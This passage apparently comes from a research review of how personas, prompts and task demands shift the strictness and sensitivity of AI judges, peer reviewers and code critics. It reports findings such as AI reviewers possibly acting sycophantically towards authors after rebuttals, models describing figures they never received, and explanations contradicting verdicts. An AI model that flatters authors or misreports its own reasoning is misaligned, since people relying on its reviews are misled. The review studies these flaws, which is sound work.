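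That is enough to estimate roughly how much could be hidden. The benchmark sizes and the students' scores imply that about 20,500 of the 64,824 answers were flawed and 44,300 were sound. A judge with 89.5% accuracy makes about 6,800 errors, perhaps 4,200 misses and 2,600 false alarms. That split would give it a sensitivity (d') of about 2.39 and a criterion (c) of about +0.37.

Now suppose a persona lowers the criterion to +0.12 without changing sensitivity. Misses fall to about 2,900 and false alarms rise to about 4,200. The judge now rejects 60% more sound answers, but its accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, which is within the range that Laddha and colleagues treat as stable. Accuracy changes so little because the judge started close to the most accurate threshold, about +0.32 here, and near that point the drop in misses almost offsets the rise in false alarms.

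The 2026 study *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* shows that a prompt can affect how lenient a judge is, though its evidence concerns the prompt's level of detail rather than personas. It compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, all of which classified between 92.7% and 98.3% of answers correctly. But the leniency rate, which measures how far judges lean towards acceptance, was 81.3% with the basic prompt and 52.4% with the longest one. Nine of the ten models became stricter as the prompts grew more detailed.

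### Letting the judges confer

Laddha and colleagues also had three judges debate each answer. The judges first gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

Discussion between judges lowered accuracy in all seven line-ups that ran at the standard length. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy, and the best mixture of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. When the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, the others persuaded a judge to abandon a correct verdict in 35 to 40% of cases. Voting without discussion made little difference to accuracy. The best panel of three reached 89.61%, just above Phi-4's 89.55%, but seven of the ten panels scored below their strongest member, by at most 0.7 points.

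All three debaters had the same role, so this isn't a persona effect. But the protocol required each to criticise, and Laddha and colleagues think this step made correct judges doubt themselves. Some of the copies also ran at a higher temperature, which may have made them less reliable before the debate began.

### Separating the label from the orders

A study of exam marking comes closest to isolating the effect of the persona label. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark 570 students' answers to a programming exam worth 35 points. Two people also marked every answer, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The models received a reference solution, a rubric and a list of the points for each item. The default persona was "a strict but fair teaching assistant".

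The three-sentence prompt for the harsher persona called the model a "HARSH teaching assistant", told it to give the minimum defensible score for faulty work, and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this persona, 14 of 17 open-weight models were at least 8 points away from the human average, about three times the gap between the two human markers. Two of them gave every student zero.

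Habibullah and colleagues then tested the parts of the persona separately. On the three models they tested this way, the "HARSH" sentence by itself changed the average error by less than two points, while adding both orders raised it to between 20 and 26. They also kept the orders and replaced "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR", which changed the error by about one to two points across five models, in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small-24B still withheld marks when the prompt used "FAIR". The orders therefore caused nearly all of the increase in error. The label had a small effect, though two points out of 35 could still matter to a student near a grade boundary.

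The harsh persona affected the strongest proprietary models less, raising the error from 1.86 to 2.75 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5.

On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same persona made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had been marking this exam too generously, so marking more harshly brought some of them closer to the human marks. A persona that improves a judge's accuracy may therefore only be offsetting an existing bias, and could make the judge less accurate on another exam.

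### Scoring without an answer key

A strict persona clearly lowers scores for essays and summaries, which have no official answer to match. In a second paper titled *Beyond Consensus* (not the one about feedback on school programs), Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. A strict scoring prompt lowered the average essay score from 3.35 to 2.73 and the average summary score from 3.94 to 3.67. Human raters averaged 3.49 for essays and 4.29 for summaries, so the strict prompt moved the models' scores further from the human ones.

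The ranking of the work hardly changed. The correlation between the models' ranking and the human one went from 0.504 to 0.499 for essays and from 0.458 to 0.447 for summaries. The strict judges marked everything down but were about as good at telling better work from worse. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion with sensitivity intact. The summary result may understate the effect, since the ordinary prompt for summaries already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator". However, Song and colleagues didn't test the label apart from the rest of the strict prompt, and the exam results suggest that the rest probably caused most of the effect.

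Prompts can also make a judge harsher without mentioning strictness. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a minimal prompt, which asks only for a score from 1 to 10, with a detailed rubric that also asks for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored answers from five models on three sets of questions, and its average score was lower with the detailed prompt in all 15 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The averages from JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for judging, moved by at most about 0.2 points in either direction. If a persona comes with a long list of criteria, the list itself could therefore lower the scores.

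Even irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter an AI judge's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. GPT-4o changed its score on 20 to 24% of responses, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Qwen3-8B on 32 to 46%.

### How much does mere rewording matter?

Any two persona prompts differ in wording as well as in role, so it helps to know how much wording matters by itself. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw every item under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words, for example whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". It also saw the same instruction twice, since models don't always agree with themselves. The cost of rewording is then

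$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

where the first term is the share of verdicts that stay the same under the new wording and the second is the share that stay the same when nothing changes. Claude Haiku, for instance, repeated its rating of a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time under identical instructions but only 79.2% of the time under reworded ones, a cost of about 21 points.

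Among judges whose answers were stable enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement on coherence, which judges rated from 1 to 5, by an average of 18.1 points. The average drop was 5.7 points on whether a statement was true, 4.5 on which of two responses was better, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant. Coherence may be harder to define than truth, but a five-point scale also gives judges more ways to change their answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the drop on coherence shrank to 7.4 points, slightly more than the drop on factual statements.

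The measure counts changed verdicts regardless of direction, so it can't show that one wording is harsher than another. But researchers who use only one prompt for each persona may mistake an effect of the prompt's wording for an effect of the role, especially on rating scales.

### What expert personas do in general

Most research on personas has models answer questions rather than judge answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models expert personas on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none when told it was an expert in a fairly specific field. As a very narrow specialist, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as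 many.

The researchers also told the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst result from each group of names or colours, so a typical name or colour would have a smaller effect. Still, if a favourite colour can affect a maths score, a persona can change a judge's verdict without any stereotype about the role. An experiment on critics should therefore include a persona unrelated to criticism.

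In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, expert roles made GPT-4o mini's answers to open-ended questions more expert but less clear, and the overall score barely changed. The best method of choosing a role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, while the overall average went from 4.39 to 4.38. The role helped slightly when people wanted advice and hurt when they wanted a concept explained.

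### Do personas matter more when the evidence leaves more room?

These results suggest that personas affect a verdict more when the evidence doesn't settle it. Strong judges with an answer key were almost equally accurate under every persona, while essay judges lowered their scores by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues' tests of maths checkers, described in the previous section, fit this pattern. Telling Qwen3-8B to be critical made it reject many more sound solutions, but only on problems it could barely check.

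The comparison between the answer-key and essay experiments is weaker than it looks, because they used different models and different strict prompts, and one measured accuracy while the other measured average scores. As the calculation above shows, a judge with an answer key could have become noticeably stricter without this showing in its accuracy.

In the exam study, the models had a reference solution and a rubric, but most of the open models still collapsed when the prompt forbade partial credit. An explicit instruction can evidently override good evidence, at least in weaker models, so the pattern is more plausible for labels and general attitudes than for explicit marking rules.

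The same study comes closest to a direct test. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the list of what each item was worth, the harsh persona did more damage in all five model families they tried. This fits the pattern, though the list is guidance on how to mark rather than evidence about the student's work. A cleaner experiment would give the same judges the same personas with and without the correct answer, and count misses and false alarms separately. Laddha and colleagues left judging without a reference answer to future work.

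## AI reviewers of scientific papers

Some AI models score scientific papers lower than human reviewers do, but others are far too generous, and the difference depends mostly on the model and its instructions. Peer review has no answer key, which leaves plenty of room for a role stereotype to influence a model's scores. The popular stereotype is harsh. Academics joke about "Reviewer 2", who finds fault with everything, and models that had absorbed this image should give lower scores than human reviewers do.

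### Are AI reviewers harsh?

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) found two AI models to be lenient reviewers. The open-weight models Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large reviewed 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. When the models saw only the text, without the authors' names, their averages for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the papers' figures raised the scores, to as much as 8.1 for Qwen.

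These scores are lenient, but the larger problem is that the models score clear rejections and clear accepts about the same. Subtracting two points from every score would bring the models' overall average close to the human one, but both groups would then get about 5, and moving the pass mark wouldn't separate them. In signal detection terms, the models have a lenient criterion (c) and a sensitivity (d') close to zero.

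Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, reading each paper with a pair of reviews and deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepts any paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule presumably accepted nearly every paper, since the models' average scores were around 7.

The comparison favors the human reviewers because Alharbi sorted most of the papers into groups by their human scores. A new set of human reviewers would probably have given the groups closer scores, though still clearly different ones. Both models were also more than a year old by the time of the audit.

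Newer models do better. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The conference had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks ("orals"), its most selective category. The models rated each paper with an even number from 0 to 10, where 4 is just below the bar for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The table shows the median ratings.

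| Conference's decision | Human reviewers (average per paper) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three models rated the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters. Gemini was more lenient than the human reviewers in every category, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8 ("accept, good paper"). GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, but were harsher on orals.

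The harshness on orals is weak evidence of a stereotype, because 6 was the closest score to 6.5 that a model could give. Papers also become orals partly because their reviewers were unusually enthusiastic, so another human reviewer would probably have liked them less too.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez prompted each model to act as an ICLR reviewer and list "one or more" weaknesses, which implies that every paper has some. Gemini's median ratings were still two points higher than the other two models'. The study didn't test a prompt without the role, so it can't show how much the role affected the ratings, but even with the role, Gemini was less strict than a human reviewer.

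### Critical and permissive reviewers

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) gave one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, several reviewer personas and had it review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The personas included a critical reviewer designed to favour rejection, a permissive one designed to favour acceptance, and a neutral default. Others had a particular focus, such as a theorist who cares about formal arguments and an empiricist who cares about experiments.

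The default reviewer matched the conference's decision to accept or reject 70.6% of the time, the critical reviewer 53.6%, and the permissive one 46.8%. Given the mix of papers, rejecting everything would score about 54.5% and accepting everything about 45.5%. When accepted and rejected papers count equally, the critical reviewer scored 50.1% and the permissive one 50.3%, while giving every paper the same verdict would score exactly 50%. Apparently, the verdicts of these two reviewers no longer depended on the papers. The model may still have been able to tell good papers from bad ones, but we can't tell from its verdicts when the threshold is that extreme.

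Sahu and colleagues also measured how much the reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The default reviewer reached about 0.5, while the critical and permissive ones were near zero or below. A reviewer that gives every paper the same verdict has a kappa of zero with every other reviewer, so these low values do not necessarily reflect independent judgment.

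The designers built the bias into these two personas, so their results show the power of a task demand and are weak evidence about the words "critical" and "permissive". The personas with a particular focus are more interesting because none of them had a stated leaning. The theorist and the empiricist had similar accuracy, at 71.9% and 67.6%. But the theorist rejected 68% of the papers that the conference had rejected and 24% of those it had accepted, while the empiricist rejected 87% and 55%. (The paper's table labels these figures as error rates, but they fit its accuracy figures only if they are shares of correct verdicts.) The theorist's criterion is therefore about +0.11 and the empiricist's about −0.62, so the empiricist was much stricter even though the two had similar sensitivity. Most machine-learning papers could use another experiment, so a reviewer told to care about experiments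 will usually find something to object to.

Sahu and colleagues then let the reviewers read a rebuttal, which made them much more lenient. The theorist now rejected only 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and the empiricist 49%. Both also rejected fewer of the accepted papers, but their sensitivity still fell, from about 1.02 to 0.59 for the empiricist and from 1.19 to 1.04 for the theorist. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy towards the authors.

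The reviewers may have become more lenient because they took promises at face value, even if they had no tendency to please. A model playing the author wrote the rebuttals, and its instructions let it propose revisions such as releasing code or adding experiments. Real rebuttals, in which authors report experiments they have already run, might distort the reviews less.

Combining the reviewers worked better than any single persona. Another model read all the reviews, checked their claims against the paper and reached 81.8% accuracy. This was close to the average human reviewer's 83.9%, even though the human reviewers had an advantage because their opinions helped determine the decisions. So the two extreme personas did little harm in a larger panel.

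### Telling a reviewer what to do when unsure

A gentler instruction makes it possible to measure both sensitivity and strictness. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, and the Automated Reviewer, which grades them using OpenAI's o4-mini. Yamada and colleagues kept the reviewer's role the same and tried adding either an instruction to accept when unsure or one to reject, as in the *TinyScientist* prompts described earlier.

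They tested the reviewer on ICLR papers and reported its false positive rate (the share of rejected papers that it accepted) and its false negative rate (the share of accepted papers that it rejected). If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, these are its false alarm and miss rates, and we can calculate d' and c from them.

| Reviewer | Misses (false positive rate) | False alarms (false negative rate) | d' | c |
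|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, base prompt | 45% | 15% | 1.16 | +0.46 |
| o4-mini, accept if unsure | 88% | 0% | – | – |
| o4-mini, reject if unsure | 18% | 41% | 1.14 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% | 1.24 | +1.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% | 0.65 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% | 0.71 | −1.53 |
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% | 0.90 | −0.50 |

Yamada and colleagues concluded that neither instruction meaningfully improved the reviewer. That is true of its ability to tell papers apart, but the instructions greatly changed its strictness. "Reject if unsure" moved the criterion (c) by 0.8 and left sensitivity (d') almost unchanged. For "accept if unsure", d' can't be calculated because the observed false alarm rate was zero. If the true rate was 1 or 2%, d' would be between about 0.9 and 1.2, and c around +1.7. Most of the error rates have margins of 7 to 11 percentage points,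 so all of these values are rough.

The choice of model mattered even more. With the same role, GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 3%. A stereotype of the harsh reviewer, learned from training text, does not easily explain such a large difference between models.

The human figures come from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Yamada and colleagues treat one committee's decisions as the truth, score the other against them, and compare the result with the final Automated Reviewer, in which o4-mini writes five reviews and then combines them as "Area Chair". On papers from 2025, which o4-mini can't have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and rejected 17% of the accepted ones. The human committee's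 figures were the reverse, 17% and 52%. Both therefore had a sensitivity of about 0.90, but the criterion was +0.50 for the Automated Reviewer and −0.50 for the committee.

The Automated Reviewer thus distinguished stronger papers from weaker ones about as well as a second human committee did, but it was far more lenient. However, the two sets of papers came from different conferences, and a human committee can accept only a limited number of papers. The second NeurIPS committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, whereas o4-mini was given no limit. The human reviewers may have been stricter more because of that limit than because of their temperament.

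A reviewer's threshold should sometimes depend on the venue. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual prompt for a top conference, rated all three below the acceptance threshold. After they adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it accepted one, the same paper that the workshop's human reviewers rated highly enough for acceptance. With only three papers, this match could be luck. But the adjustment was reasonable, because the word "workshop" gives the model information about the standard that the paper has to meet.

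### Are the criticisms correct?

A reviewer can reach the right decision and still give the authors a list of bad objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could inspect the authors' code and search the web.

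The scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, 83.7% of Claude's and 81.9% of Gemini's. The figure was 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the worst. So the models' criticisms were wrong more often than a good human reviewer's and about as often as a poor one's. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

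The models' correct criticisms were also more important on average than those of the best human reviewers. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewers.

The prompt allowed the models to raise from zero to five criticisms. Every AI review raised at least two, and the average was 4.2. The models were not necessarily too critical, since the human reviewers, who had no maximum, averaged 8.8 on the same manuscripts, and nearly all first drafts can be improved.

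The models were often too severe, though. Of the scientists' 260 comments on the weaknesses of AI reviews, 54 were about ignorance of the field's norms, 46 about excessive or irrelevant demands, and 37 about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. GPT-5.2, for example, faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the expert explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. A human reviewer from outside the field might have made the same complaint. This kind of harshness seems to come from a lack of knowledge, so changing the reviewer's role probably wouldn't fix it.

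Asking several models for a review isn't much of a safeguard either. When the study paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. If three AI reviewers raise the same objection, it may only be because they share a tendency to raise it.

A much larger trial found a similar tendency to nitpick. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers in autumn 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI and human reviews on a five-point scale. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for finding technical errors, but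 also 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points higher for containing technical errors of their own.

The respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because these reviews contained no score or recommendation, and so no call to reject the paper. Without scores or recommendations, the trial also can't show whether the system's verdicts would have been harsh.

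### Errors planted on purpose

Planting errors in papers tests AI reviewers without relying on experts, who can disagree about whether a criticism is right. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 of the ICLR papers, for example by changing a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but leaving it as 2.25 in the results. With an ordinary review prompt, Qwen and Pixtral found 12.1% of the errors. Neither caught any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received.

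Detection rose to 22.2% when the task demands included checking the numbers in the abstract against the results and the claims about figures against the figures. But Alharbi used this prompt only on papers with planted errors, so it isn't clear whether it also led the models to report errors in sound papers.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tried to build the checking into the reviewer itself with *ProReviewer*, a specially trained version of the small model Qwen3-8B. The system keeps a log of its notes, open questions and the claims made in the paper under review. At each step it chooses which part of the paper to read next and updates the log, for instance by marking a claim as weak when the experiments don't support it. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite an entry in the log. On 115 papers with one planted logical error each, ProReviewer found 27% of the errors. The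 next best system, the AI Scientist's review method running on the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, found 21%, and the others found between 2 and 19%.

ProReviewer's training also slightly encourages criticism. One of its rewards depends on whether the review is complete, and a complete review must include at least one weakness. This creates an incentive to find fault with every paper, however good. A complete review must also include at least one strength, so the same reward could equally teach the model to praise bad papers.

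The AAAI system had a higher detection rate on a different test. Biswas and colleagues made 783 flawed versions of papers from the previous year's conference, with flaws in anything from the maths to the claimed importance of the work. A single review prompt caught 42.9% of the flaws. The full system, which examines five aspects of a paper in separate stages and then criticises its own draft, caught 63.9%. The flaws and the rules for counting a detection differed between the three tests, so a rate of 64% in one and 27% in another doesn't mean one system is more than twice as good.

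Models had detected some of the missed flaws but left them out of their reviews. Fang and colleagues found errors that ProReviewer had recorded in its log but not in its review. In the AAAI system, the stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of significance flaws, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. A role could plausibly affect this last step, since a gentler reviewer might leave out faults it had found.

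These tests show how often a reviewer catches a flaw, but measuring sensitivity also requires knowing how often it raises false alarms. A reviewer that lists fifty complaints will catch more planted errors than one that lists five, but it will also waste more of the authors' time. Running the same reviewer on the unaltered papers and counting its unfounded complaints would measure the false alarms.

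### Reacting to a paper's tone

An AI reviewer might also respond to how a paper sounds. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which DeepSeek-R1 reviewed 100 human-written ICLR papers alongside papers on the same topics by an AI system. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of the matched comparisons and the human-written one in 26%. Human judges didn't share this preference. To save time, Li and colleagues had the AI system predict its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The reviewer had no way of knowing this, but its scores evidently reflected the prose. DeepSeek models also wrote the AI-written papers, so some of the gap may be a preference for their own style.

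DeepSeek-R1 kept giving some human-written papers low scores through several rounds of revision, although human judges considered the papers valuable. Li and colleagues attribute this to an aversion to critical statements, such as discussions of risk or fairness. They also mention earlier evidence that AI reviewers put too much weight on limitations that authors disclose. One possible explanation is that a model that has to list weaknesses can copy them from the paper's limitations section and then lower the score to match. Authors could then improve their scores by being less honest about the limitations of their work.

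DeepSeek-R1 may have marked down papers about risk or fairness for reasons other than tone, such as their aims and methods, which often differ from those of papers that propose a faster algorithm. A better test would be to rewrite a single paper's discussion of risks in more and less critical language, keeping the facts and results the same.

Alharbi ran a similar experiment on author identity, adding prestigious or obscure affiliations to the same papers. The affiliations made almost no difference to the scores. Qwen's average was 7.43 without affiliations, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that gives nearly every paper about a 7 has little room to favour any of them. A test of tone should therefore use a reviewer whose scores already distinguish good papers from bad ones.

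## Critics that are asked to find faults

The main danger with critics is that a model searching for faults may report some even when the work is sound. Most experiments on critics use computer code or reasoning problems, where researchers can establish whether the work was sound.

### Rejecting code that works

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to check whether short Python programs matched a description of what they should do. They took more than 700 tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one, and the models judged them without running any code.

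There were three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The full prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table gives the results on HumanEval in per cent. (The paper's term for false alarms is "false negatives".)

| Model | False alarms: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
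|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the shortest prompt, it missed only four of the 164 buggy programs. With the full prompt, it caught them all but rejected 77 more correct programs. On MBPP, its false alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

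Asking for an explanation didn't make every model stricter. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks when it had to explain itself, and Gemini barely changed. Asking for a fix as well raised false alarms above the verdict-only level for every model on every benchmark, though Gemini's increase may have been chance. When Jin and Chen later reran the full prompt while testing a filter for wrong rejections, Gemini's false alarms were slightly below its verdict-only level on all three benchmarks. Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0% between the two runs of the same prompt, so small differences between prompts mean little. GPT-4o's increase is much too large to be explained by this variation, and its false-alarm rate reached 70.7% in the second run.

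### The request or the role?

According to the paper, the three prompts give the model the same information and differ only in the output they require. If so, the extra rejections come from the required output, not from a role label. The full prompt does assign a role, telling the model it is a senior software engineer specialising in code review. Jin and Chen publish the complete text of only this prompt, so readers can't check that the other two used the same role. But "senior software engineer" isn't an especially fault-finding role, and it seems unlikely to have nearly tripled GPT-4o's false alarms.

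The full prompt also requires the verdict first. Language models write their output in order, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, provided the model kept to the requested order and didn't reason beforehand. The model must have reacted to the instructions themselves. Two of the three steps apply only after a "no" and none applies only after a "yes", which may suggest that the code is faulty and would be a case of the presupposition described earlier. The model can't have been avoiding work, since answering "yes" would have let it skip the other two steps.

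GPT-4o's explanations sometimes contradicted its verdicts. In 93% of the 61 contradictions, it rejected the code and then wrote an explanation that supported it. Gemini tended to do the opposite, accepting code and then describing defects in it. (GPT-4o itself classified the explanations, so these counts are approximate.)

### Stricter, but not clearly more discerning

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, we can work out whether the full prompt changed its sensitivity (d') or its criterion (c). Misses fell from 2.44% to 0.61%, so the share of buggy programs it rejected, H, rose from 0.9756 to 0.9939. The share of correct programs it rejected, F, rose from 0.262 to 0.360. This gives

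$$d'_{\text{short}} = 1.970 - (-0.637) \approx 2.61, \qquad d'_{\text{full}} = 2.506 - (-0.358) \approx 2.86$$

$$c_{\text{short}} = -\frac{1.970 - 0.637}{2} \approx -0.67, \qquad c_{\text{full}} = -\frac{2.506 - 0.358}{2} \approx -1.07$$

Claude apparently became stricter and slightly more discerning, but the gain in discernment depends on a single program. Its 0.61% miss rate is one program out of 164, and if it had missed one more, its d' would have been back at 2.61, while c would still have moved to −0.95. In the second run it missed 1.9% of the buggy programs and rejected 46.0% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of about 2.17 and a c of about −0.99. The criterion was therefore close to −1 in both runs, while sensitivity rose in one and fell in the other.

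GPT-4o's shift was much larger. Its c moved from −0.65 to −1.68, and its d' fell from 2.55 to 2.13. The calculation includes the usual correction for extreme rates because GPT-4o missed nothing with the full prompt.

### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections from all five models by the reason given. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13.2% it alleged an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

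Some of these objections may be fairer than they look. A short description can leave open what a program should do in unusual cases, and the benchmark's correct program follows only one reading. Jin and Chen acknowledge this ambiguity, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o objected so much more often to the same programs when the prompt changed.

A harsh critic can also reject buggy code without having found the bug. When GPT-4o and Claude correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, their explanations named the right type of bug only 59.1% and 65.0% of the time, respectively. These figures probably understate how often the models found the bug, because the categories overlap. In the paper's example, a program that counts digits stops its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to this condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic rather than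 as a wrong value, which was the official label.

### The price of finding more bugs

OpenAI met the same trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of the result. CriticGPT learned to write the kind of critique they ranked highly. It caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but it also reported trivial or nonexistent problems much more often.

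The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and also a false or trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each program, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n$$

where r is a learned estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a bonus for length. A larger λ produced more thorough critiques with more invented problems. They didn't know which setting would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

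People who started from CriticGPT's drafts wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's but with fewer invented problems, a balance the model could not match alone. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that a person can be most useful for catching a critic's false alarms.

CriticGPT's training may have taught it to expect faults, since most of the code it saw contained a bug that someone had deliberately inserted. But critics trained without this code did much worse in automated tests. The inserted bugs also gave the programmers who ranked critiques something definite to look for, and their rankings agreed less when the code had no inserted bug.

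*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. In one condition, the model reviewed the change once. In the other, it then got its own review back with a prompt saying that it had probably missed important bugs, and had to look again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the comments into those that found the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant or useless comments).

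| Model | Condition | Known bugs found | Comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One review | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Looked again | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | One review | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Looked again | 27.6% | 52.3% |

The paper's definitions let us convert these percentages into rough comment counts. When GPT-5.2 looked again, it found ten more bugs and produced about 160 more noise comments. GPT-5-mini found 16 more bugs and produced about 550 more noise comments, roughly 35 per extra bug. Whether an extra bug is worth that many useless comments depends on the bug. Most developers would stop reading, but one checking code for a bank might accept them.

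This harshness was intended. The second prompt included the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the issue" and stated that reporting a possible bug was better than missing a real one. The first prompts also differed between the two conditions, which may explain some of the change. Because every pull request contained a bug, the experiment couldn't measure how often either model would have found nothing wrong with a sound one.

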